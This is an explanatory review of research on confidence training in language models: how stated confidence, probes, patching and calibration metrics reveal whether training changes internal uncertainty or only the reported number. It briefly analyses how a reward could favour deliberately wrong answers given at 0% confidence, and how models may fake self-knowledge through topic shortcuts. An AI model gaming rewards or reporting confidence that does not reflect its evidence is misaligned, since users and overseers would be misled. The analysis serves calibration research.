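# Does training a language model's confidence reports change its internal uncertainty or only its words?

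## Stated confidence, internal uncertainty and confidence training

A large language model can state how likely its own answer is to be right, for example by ending a reply with "Confidence: 95%" when the prompt asks for a probability. Confidence training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make these numbers match how often the answers are right. The numbers do match accuracy better after training, but it is much less clear what changes inside the model. Training could alter the model's internal estimate of whether it is right, the link from that estimate to the words, or only the words.

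*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 95% confidence to a physician about a diagnosis it gets right 40% of the time. Suppose a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations gives this diagnosis a 40% chance of being right, so the internal signal differs from the written number. Training that brings the written number down to 40% would help the physician. But the new number would look the same whether training had changed the internal signal, connected an existing signal to the output, or just taught the model to write lower numbers about diagnoses.

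### How a model produces the number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector of activations, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, which a stack of layers updates in turn. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model used in many of these studies, has 28 layers. The vector at one position and layer is a hidden state. Many papers call the running sum that the layers add to the "residual stream". After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

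A language model generates the "95" in "Confidence: 95%" the same way it generates every other token, and nothing in the architecture ties the number to the answer's chance of being right. The model may write "95" because its hidden states carry evidence that the answer is good, or because the confidence levels people state in its training text are usually high. Models without confidence training mostly write numbers near the top of the scale, which fits the second explanation.

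Reading hidden states requires the model's weights. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, could therefore test only the stated confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used five open models of up to 32 billion parameters for all internal analyses. For the same reason, nearly all the internal evidence in the literature comes from open-weight models of about 3 to 70 billion parameters.

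### Measures of internal uncertainty

Internal uncertainty means information in a model's activations or output probabilities about how likely its answer is to be right, or about how settled the answer is. These are different properties, and each of the usual measures captures one or the other.

The easiest measure to compute is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. It works best on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that when the prompt lists lettered options, so that each answer is a single token, the largest models' probabilities match their accuracy well. In free-form answers, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split the probability, so each looks less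 likely than the answer really is. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, argue more generally that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to word a claim rather than uncertainty about the claim itself. When models reason before answering, the probability can instead be too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such a model has usually settled on an answer in its chain of thought, so the tokens of its final answer are nearly certain whether or not the answer is correct.

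Entropy over answer options, the sum of −p log p, summarises the whole distribution instead of one answer's share. Four options at 25% each give 2 bits, the maximum. Putting 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others gives 0.24 bits, whether the favoured option is right or wrong. In free text, entropy over tokens also depends on wording. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) separates high entropy caused by different answers from high entropy caused by different spellings of one answer, such as "St" and "Saint".

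Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give examples from Llama 2 Chat 70B. Asked which country has fado as its national music, the model answered Portugal every time, so there was one group and the entropy was zero. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different function in each sample, so the entropy was high. The grouping can fail. On a question about when a television service launched, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged uncertainty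 when there was almost none.

P(True), a measure from Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability a model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. This is closer to an assessment of the answer than the probability of generating it is, but it is still measured from the model's output.

A linear probe reads the hidden states themselves. The recipe is to run the model on a few thousand questions, save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position each time, mark the answers right or wrong from an answer key, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that

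P(right) = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then tests the fitted formula on questions it has not seen. Kale uses exactly this form, with 1,800 questions per subject area split 60 to 40. Miao and Ungar fit their probe to a finer target, the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were right. A probe measures whatever its labels encode, though, and the labels need not be about correctness. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with each other, which makes those probes a measure of settledness.

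The distinction matters most for misconceptions. A model that has absorbed the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that wrong answer in every sample, with high token probability and low entropy by any definition. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not suit consistent errors of this kind. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty measures with correctness probes using AUROC, a score for how well a measure ranks right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.44 and 0.64 across four models, while the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The probes' advantage disappeared on three ordinary question sets, where, with Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 and a classifier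 on the hidden states reached 0.91 to 0.97.

Training on labeled answers can't fully explain the probes' advantage on misconceptions, since a probing method that uses no labels still reached 0.80 and 0.85 on the two 7-billion-parameter models. A more serious limit is that the probes were applied to correct and incorrect answers from the dataset. Cho and colleagues leave open how well the result carries over to answers the model writes itself.

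A study that reports "no change in internal uncertainty" after training needs to specify which measure stayed the same. In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues examined, sampling agreement correlated moderately with the probes, while raw stated confidence correlated with them at only 0.086. Even two forms of stated confidence, scores from 0 to 100 and five verbal labels from "certain" to "no idea", correlated with each other at only 0.126 on the same questions.

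### Reading a signal and testing whether the model uses it

High probe accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, or at least information from which the probe can work it out. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a probe may learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model encodes. Ghosh and colleagues checked for this with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 factual-recall settings, it did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe became informative, so a probe like that may be detecting the question's topic. Probes can also generalize poorly. Those that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA alone averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 across three other question sets.

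Even a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes, so showing that a hidden state affects the output requires an intervention. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, could decode correctness and stated confidence from places in the network where intervening had no effect on the stated confidence.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Suppose a model states 90% confidence after one question and 30% after a second. The researcher reruns the second question and replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one saved from the first run. If the model now states close to 90%, that hidden state carries information that the stated number depends on. If the number doesn't change, the model either doesn't use the information there or has another copy elsewhere. Repeating the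 swap across layers and positions shows where the number comes from.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's hidden states while it writes. Miao and Ungar found a direction for stated confidence by asking a model each question under eleven prompts, which encouraged it to be anything from timid to certain. For each question, they averaged the hidden states from runs where the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average from runs where it stated less than 25%. They then averaged these differences over all the questions. Because each difference compares runs on the same question, the question's difficulty doesn't affect the result. At test time, they added a positive multiple of the direction to raise stated confidence or a negative multiple to lower it.

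Any sufficiently large push will disturb a model, so steering experiments need a control. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along their correctness direction, the error rate on held-out questions ranged from 61% to 52%, depending on the strength and sign of the push. Steering along a random direction with a push of the same size changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. When they instead erased the correctness direction from the hidden states, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the probe needs the direction, but it is little evidence of whether the model does.

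### Scoring stated confidence

Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that answers given a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from calibration, with zero being perfect. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Some papers use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

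A model can have an ECE of zero even when its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states 70% confidence in every answer. All ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is zero. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER* about this case, in which a model always states its average accuracy.

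AUROC detects this because it measures the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. If a second model states 90% confidence for the seven right answers and 60% for the three wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

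The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.12, so the second comes out ahead despite its poor calibration. Real measurements show the same split. Damani and colleagues scored two internal measures on a 7-billion-parameter model answering HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

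| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Invented example: 90% if right, 60% if wrong | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Linear probe (Damani and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Answer-token probability (Damani and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

The model answered 63% of these questions correctly, so assigning 63% confidence to every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.23. The probe's Brier score was no better, although its ECE was respectable. This may be because the probe read only the final layer. Kale found that the correctness signal was easiest to read in the middle layers and that calibration often got worse towards the end of the network.

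Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast on 842 questions after rescaling each signal to fit observed accuracy. Stated confidence had about half the expected calibration error of sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but it had half the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Its overall Brier score was also worse.

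A fall in ECE alone does not show that training changed anything beyond the model's words. A model can lower its ECE by relabelling, for example by writing 50% wherever it used to write 90% and 30% wherever it used to write 80%. Relabelling that keeps the order of the old numbers leaves AUROC unchanged. A rise in AUROC means that the stated number now reflects something it did not reflect before, although that could be something as shallow as the topic of the question.

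### How confidence training works

The earliest method is supervised training on examples that pair questions and the model's own answers with the confidence values it should write. Nobody has the correct confidence for a single answer, so Lin and colleagues estimated it from groups of problems. They divided arithmetic problems into narrow types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and used that percentage as the label for every problem of that type, which gave about 10,000 training examples. They note that the label can be silly for "10 × 10 = 100", which GPT-3 gets right although it fails most two-digit multiplications. A model could also fit such labels perfectly by recognising the type of problem, without drawing on anything about the particular answer.

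Labels for individual questions reduce that risk. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) has Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and uses the percentage of correct answers as the label. Sampling takes computation, and ten samples still give only a rough estimate.

ConfTuner, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, does without confidence labels. It needs only one answer per question and a verdict on it. At the position where the model is about to write its confidence, the method reads off the probabilities q₀, q₁, … q₁₀₀ that the model assigns to the tokens 0 to 100, rescaled to sum to one. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

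Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

This is the model's expected Brier score if it drew its confidence from that distribution. After a wrong answer, putting all the probability on "99" gives a loss of 0.98, and putting it all on "5" gives a loss of 0.0025. Over many answers whose true chance of being right is η, the expected loss from writing i is (i/100 − η)² plus a constant that doesn't depend on i. The loss is therefore lowest when all the probability is on the token nearest to η. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

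Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each. On HotpotQA, the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.48 to 0.04 while its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74, so much of the improvement could have come from relabelling the old confidence scores without changing their order. Such relabelling cannot explain the result for Ministral-8B, where the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.52, which is near chance, to 0.79.

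Reinforcement learning goes further, since it trains the answer and the confidence together. Ordinary training of reasoning models pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes a lucky guess as good as a sound answer. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty in writing and then state a confidence p. It subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

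- if the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (p − 1)² = 2p − p²;
- if the answer is wrong, the reward is −p².

Let a be the true chance that the answer is right and p the stated confidence. The expected reward is a(2p − p²) + (1 − a)(−p²), which simplifies to 2ap − p². It is highest at p = a, where its slope, 2a − 2p, is zero. With a = 0.3, stating 0.95 earns about −0.33 on average, and stating 0.3 earns 0.09.

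The same expression can be written as a² − (p − a)², where (p − a)² is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence. A model that states the right confidence can expect a reward of a², which grows with a, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The correctness reward is necessary because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the top score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with the correctness reward, a logarithmic penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that states 0.3 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct would expect about −0.31, whereas a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get 0.

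Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with each reward. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for the correctness-only model, and its accuracy was less than one point lower. The written analysis contributed less than the reward did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09, and prompting the correctness-only model to write one left its ECE at 0.34.

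Later variants differ mainly in what the confidence report is trained to match and where the model gives it. Finlay and colleagues train confidence stated before any reasoning on the share of sampled attempts that succeed, because it can reflect only the question. They train confidence stated after the answer on whether that answer was right, because it can reflect the answer itself. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with two reserved tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and takes the relative probability of the high-confidence token as the report. Strictly, this is an output probability trained to serve as a report, not stated confidence.

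None of these objectives directly constrains hidden states. Each scores a number or a distribution over tokens, and training adjusts whichever weights improve the score. The RLCR results hint that the improvement came from information the model already had, since a model trained only for correctness held roughly as much information about its own errors as the RLCR model reported. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's stated confidence ranked its answers no better than chance, but the probabilities of its answer tokens ranked them at 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. On mathematics, the token probabilities were close to chance, but a probe on the correctness-only model reached 0.65, compared with RLCR's 0.67.

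## What training could change, and what each possibility predicts

Confidence training could change a model in at least four ways, and one training run can produce several of them at once.

The smallest change is relabelling, which alters only the output mapping and leaves the earlier computation unchanged. It doesn't require training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of two scores, cut the ECE of stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.032 without changing the model's weights.

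Training could instead strengthen the readout, the computation that carries internal uncertainty to the stated number. A model's hidden states may separate good answers from bad ones even though it writes 95% after both. With a stronger readout, the same hidden states would lead it to write 90% after a good answer and 40% after a bad one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets confidence training as sharpening the late-stage mapping from hidden states to the output. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) offers a precedent from another task, keeping track of which entity has which attribute. Three fine-tuned versions of a model still used the base model's circuit for this task, with extra components that serve the same function.

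A deeper change would alter the internal estimate, so that the hidden states carry different information about whether the answer is right. For example, the model might learn to compare its answer with alternatives it previously ignored. This is more plausible when the method has the model write an analysis before it states its confidence, because the analysis gives it new text, and therefore new hidden states, to draw on.

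Finally, the model could learn to base its confidence reports on a cue that correlates with accuracy, most obviously the question's topic, instead of on its evidence about the particular answer. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, far too small to know many facts. Given only the question, the classifier predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 across six question sets. A model could therefore appear to know its own limits just by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

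A stronger readout is hard to distinguish from a substitute because hidden states also encode the topic, and a stronger readout of the topic would itself be a substitute. In practice, the difference is whether the stated confidence separates right from wrong answers within a topic. Mixtures are also likely. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) treats trained confidence as tracking more than one signal, depending on how similar the test questions are to the training data.

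### Why good calibration cannot decide

Take an invented model that answers 500 questions in each of two topics. It gets 80% right in topic A and 40% right in topic B. Its hidden states contain a flag that is either high or low:

| Topic | Internal flag | Questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 400 | 95% |
| A | low | 100 | 20% |
| B | high | 100 | 90% |
| B | low | 400 | 27.5% |

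Suppose that after training the model states the topic average, 80% for everything in A and 40% for everything in B. These numbers are perfectly calibrated, although they ignore the flag. The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in A and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in B, which averages to 0.20. If the model instead states the accuracy for each combination of topic and flag, ECE is again zero and the Brier score is

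(400 × 0.0475 + 100 × 0.16 + 100 × 0.09 + 400 × 0.1994) / 1,000 ≈ 0.124.

| What the model states | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| The topic average | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| The flag's average: 94% if high, 26% if low | 0 | 0.85 | 0.124 |
| The average for that topic and flag | 0 | 0.86 | 0.124 |

The Brier score separates the reports here only because the example specifies how good the flag is. In a real experiment, nobody knows the best achievable score, so 0.20 could come from a good substitute or from a weak readout. AUROC has the same problem, since topic averages reach 0.71, about as high as RLCR's 0.69 on HotpotQA. Within either topic, however, the topic average has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while the flag reaches 0.88 in A and 0.71 in B. Computing AUROC separately for each topic is therefore an easy way to detect this particular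 substitute.

Calibration also depends on which questions are in the test set. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that an estimator with no calibration error on a benchmark can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it. In the example, 500 questions have a low flag. The model that states topic averages gives 80% confidence on the 100 from topic A, where it is right 20% of the time, and 40% on the 400 from topic B, where it is right 27.5% of the time. Its ECE on these questions is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.22. Its ECE on the high-flag questions is also 0.22, but there the model is underconfident instead of overconfident, so the errors cancel over the full set.

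Real training runs point to different possibilities, even with the same reward. RLCR improved AUROC on HotpotQA, but when Wang, Luo and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, ECE fell and AUROC didn't improve, which is the pattern relabelling would produce (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, so it hadn't learned a good substitute based on difficulty either.

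Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the numbers the model wrote before training. Fewer than 5% of its confidence reports were below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually tries, and the learning signal for each confidence value is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J),

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all values. A value that the model writes once in a thousand attempts gets almost no push, however good it would be. Moving probability among a few familiar high numbers is much easier. The researchers got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples that covered the whole confidence scale, which improved both calibration and discrimination in the reinforcement learning that followed.

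### What each possibility predicts

Telling the four possibilities apart requires measuring hidden states, or behaviour other than the stated number. The rough predictions below assume that each change happens alone.

| | Probe fitted before training, reused after | Freshly fitted probe | Patching | New topics | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | works as before | no better than before | same effects on a new scale | ranks answers no better than before | unchanged |
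| Stronger readout | works as before | no better than before | states that carry correctness move the number more | ranks better wherever the internal signal works | unchanged, but agrees better with the number |
| Changed estimate | may improve or fail | more accurate | trained model's states improve the untrained model's numbers | improves if the new estimate generalises | changes too |
| Substitute | works as before | no better than before | only the cue, such as topic, moves the number | near chance within a topic | unchanged, and can contradict the number |

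Probes mainly distinguish a changed estimate from the other three possibilities, which leave the correctness information unchanged. A fair comparison has to read the hidden states before the model writes its confidence number, because afterwards a probe can read the number itself. It should also use the same answers before and after training. Reinforcement learning changes which answers are wrong, so a probe may otherwise improve only because the remaining errors are easier to spot.

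If the old probe fails after training, the model may still encode the same information in a different form. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes perform worse as a model continues to train. In all nine cases, their performance was restored by an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between the old and new hidden states. The map was fitted without labels, so it cannot have given the probe new information about the property being measured.

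A probe fitted before training can also keep working after the direction it reads has rotated considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests, not confidence, on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to models trained from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Even a 35-degree rotation leaves about 82% of the separation along the old direction (cos 35° ≈ 0.82). A measured rotation is therefore poor evidence that the model's internal estimate changed.

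A freshly fitted probe may predict correctness better after training even if the model's internal estimate hasn't improved. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared two ways of predicting whether an answer is right. One was a small network reading the last layer of a frozen model. The other also trained low-rank adapters, small additions to the model's weights, and it did better on open-ended questions. Training may have created a better estimate, or the adapters may have carried existing information to the last layer from the middle layers, where Kale found correctness easiest to read. A fresh probe at the last layer would improve in both cases, so distinguishing them requires probes at every layer.

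Patching can distinguish a stronger readout from a substitute if the researcher chooses the pairs of questions well. One useful pair is two questions from topic A in the example, one with a high flag and one with a low flag. If the model bases its stated confidence on the flag, copying the right hidden state from the high-flag run into the low-flag run should raise the number from about 20% towards 95%. If the model states the topic average, it writes 80% in both runs and the patch changes nothing. When both questions have high flags but come from different topics, patching should barely change a number based on the flag, but should move a topic average from 40% to 80%. Patching from an arbitrary confident question into an arbitrary unconfident one would mix the two effects. Relabelling changes only the scale, so a patch that used to move the number from 80% to 90% might now move it from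 30% to 50%.

Swapping internal states between a model's base and fine-tuned versions shows which part of the computation training changed. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the KV cache, which stores what a model has computed about earlier tokens for use in writing the next one. They tested twelve fine-tuned behaviours, none involving confidence, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For habits such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests, the fine-tuned model's cache was mostly enough to produce the behaviour in the base model, and the base model's cache mostly removed it from the fine-tuned one. Skills such as converting text to phonetic spelling depended mainly on the fine-tuned weights being used while the model was generating its output.

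A confidence-trained model's cache could improve the base model's confidence numbers even if training had not changed the internal estimate. Loos and Eberle found that replying in German, an output habit, transferred through the cache, and that much of the effect came from template tokens that were identical in every training example. A general habit of writing lower numbers could transfer the same way. The cache would be evidence of a changed estimate only if it improved the ranking of answers within a topic as well as shifting the average.

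A poor result on new topics could mean that the model learned a substitute for its internal uncertainty, or that it reads an internal signal that works less well there. A substitute learned from familiar topics should fail on unfamiliar ones, and Seo and colleagues' small encoder did. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, its AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test domains were absent from training. But the AUROC of a network reading Llama-3-8B's own hidden states also dropped, from 0.89 to 0.70. The gap between the two grew, which suggests that the hidden states contain something beyond topic, although that signal was also less reliable on new topics.

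A model's decisions offer a check on its confidence that doesn't depend on its words. Ghosh and colleagues offered untrained Qwen2.5 models 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. The models had stated at least 90% confidence in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed on 26.8% of those. At 90%, answering would earn 0.7 points on average, so the stated confidence doesn't explain the passes.

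Under the same scoring, the invented model would earn 410 points by answering only when the flag is high, and 200 by answering only in topic A. If its decisions followed the flag while its stated confidence followed the topic, it would answer the 100 high-flag questions in B despite rating them at 40%, and pass on the 100 low-flag questions in A despite rating them at 80%. Contradictions like these would be good evidence of a substitute. A changed estimate should change the decisions too, if they draw on the same internal signal. The test only works when the model decides without seeing its stated number, since a model that has just written "40%" may pass because of that text.

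### The original question, with GPT-3

Lin and colleagues first asked in 2022 what a model learns when it is trained to report its confidence. They trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems, keeping the original answers throughout. They then tested it on multiplication and division problems, and on questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". They could use the model only through OpenAI's interface and couldn't see its hidden states, so they compared its stated confidence with what simpler explanations would predict.

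| Brier score (lower is better) | Many right answers | Multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as numbers | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Stated confidence, as five labels | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Simple heuristics | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Linear probe on GPT-3 embeddings | 0.312 | 0.140 |
| Best constant from training | 0.341 | 0.153 |

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" first considers whether GPT-3 was just writing out the probability of its answer tokens. Results on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime, count against this. Token probability is spread over all the acceptable answers, so each one looks unlikely, and stated confidence did much better. On multiplication and division, stated confidence and token probability were only moderately correlated across types of problem. Token probability scored better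 than stated confidence there, so copying it would have improved GPT-3's score.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether simple heuristics could account for stated confidence. They used a logistic regression to predict confidence from the number of digits, the operator and the number format, three features known to affect how hard a problem is for GPT-3. The regression did worse than stated confidence on both sets, and they concluded that such heuristics could not fully explain the results. But on problems with many right answers, it scored 0.297, only slightly worse than the 0.290 for the comparable version of stated confidence, which used five labels. Three hand-picked features are also a weak substitute for what GPT-3 could have learned about the difficulty of arithmetic. GPT-3 may have learned from its original training data that multiplication is harder than addition, which a regression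 fitted only to addition and subtraction could not learn.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" offers tentative evidence that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had, which would be a stronger readout. A linear probe on embeddings from a related GPT-3 model could partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Putting 50 worked examples in the prompt, instead of training the model, also brought its calibration close to that of the fine-tuned version. Fifty examples seem too few to build new features for such varied problems, and prompting doesn't change the weights. Neither result rules out a substitute, though, because the existing features could represent how hard a type of problem is rather than the model's uncertainty about its answer.

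The training labels favoured a substitute, since each one was GPT-3's average accuracy on a type of problem. If GPT-3 gets one of two similar problems right, both labels are 50%, and a model that correctly wrote 100% for one and 0% for the other would be penalised. As training continued, Lin and colleagues saw the model fit the averages increasingly well while its error on individual problems levelled off or rose, so they stopped after about 2,700 examples.

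Two years later, Kapoor and colleagues tested the substitute more directly. They compared it to judging whether a friend has made a mistake in a foreign language by looking up her error rate for that language in a spreadsheet, which requires recognising the language but not understanding it. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels for right and wrong, so the model could learn only from the questions. It still did about as well as the small network on frozen hidden states, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The trained estimates therefore relied partly on the kind of question and partly on the answer itself.

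However, a model can use the answer without using self-knowledge. Mistral 7B, trained in the same way, predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. Such training may work partly by strengthening a general ability to judge answers from any source.

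## What probes find in models not trained to report confidence

Confidence training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or from an instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow requests. If the hidden states of these models already hold good information about whether an answer is correct, confidence training may only need to strengthen the link between that information and the model's reports. Otherwise, better reports would require changing the model's internal estimate or finding a substitute for it.

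### Stated confidence near the ceiling

Small instruction-tuned models mostly report the same few high confidence numbers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven such models 524 trivia questions and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models stated 95% or more in 91.7% of their replies, and two never went below 50%. The few lower numbers carried some information, since AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Relabelling can do little here, because it can't separate answers that have the same number. As Cacioli points out, these high numbers don't show that the models lack internal uncertainty. The study used one short prompt and always took the model's most likely token, and other prompts may produce more varied numbers.

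A model's token probabilities sometimes vary when its stated confidence doesn't. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on identifying dishes in photographs that were either clean or degraded by blur, glare, darkness and similar faults. Average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, while accuracy ranged from 22% on the darkest images to nearly 100% on clean ones. Under strong glare, where the model made about 13 errors in 100, the probability of its answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence. The scores on clean images (0.92 against 0.49) are unreliable because the model made only one error there. On the darkest images, where most answers were wrong, token probability did no better than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.68).

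Stated confidence also depends heavily on how it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. They asked for confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. If all three measured the same thing, they should rank the questions similarly, and the researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. All three correlations were far lower, at 0.13 between the number and the label, 0.25 between the label and the decision, and −0.07 between the number and the decision. This is partly because the numbers were bunched near the top of the scale, so small differences among them largely determined the ranking. The low correlations show that the reports are unreliable, but a model with a good internal estimate could still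 give unreliable reports.

After rescaling, these reports had a low ECE but only half the resolution of sampling agreement, because they stayed near the average. The models answered 28% of the questions in that comparison correctly, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task the rescaled confidence never rose above 50%. The probes' resolution (0.052) was closer to that of sampling agreement (0.064). Rescaling each combination separately also raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probes from 0.09 to 0.83, but Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the higher correlation to differences in difficulty between the combinations.

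Probes trained on correctness also predict it better than stated confidence does. In the open models Kale tested, the best linear probe's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher on factual recall and logical reasoning, and its calibration error was nearly half as large.

### Directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If the hidden states predict accuracy better than the stated number does, the model may be failing to use what it has. Miao and Ungar looked for an explanation in the geometry of the hidden states. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions from mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions, and gave the models three kinds of prompt:

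- the correctness prompt asks for an answer and doesn't mention confidence;
- the confidence prompt asks how likely the model is to solve the problem and tells it not to solve it;
- the joint prompt asks for the confidence number first and then for a solution.

The probes in these experiments read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The confidence they measured is therefore a forecast of how the model will do on a problem, not a judgement of a finished answer.

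For each layer, the researchers fitted two probes by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. One predicted the model's accuracy over 50 attempts from its hidden states under the correctness prompt. The other predicted the number the model output under the confidence prompt. For the Qwen base model, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variance on test questions (an R² of 0.55), and the best confidence probe explained 85%.

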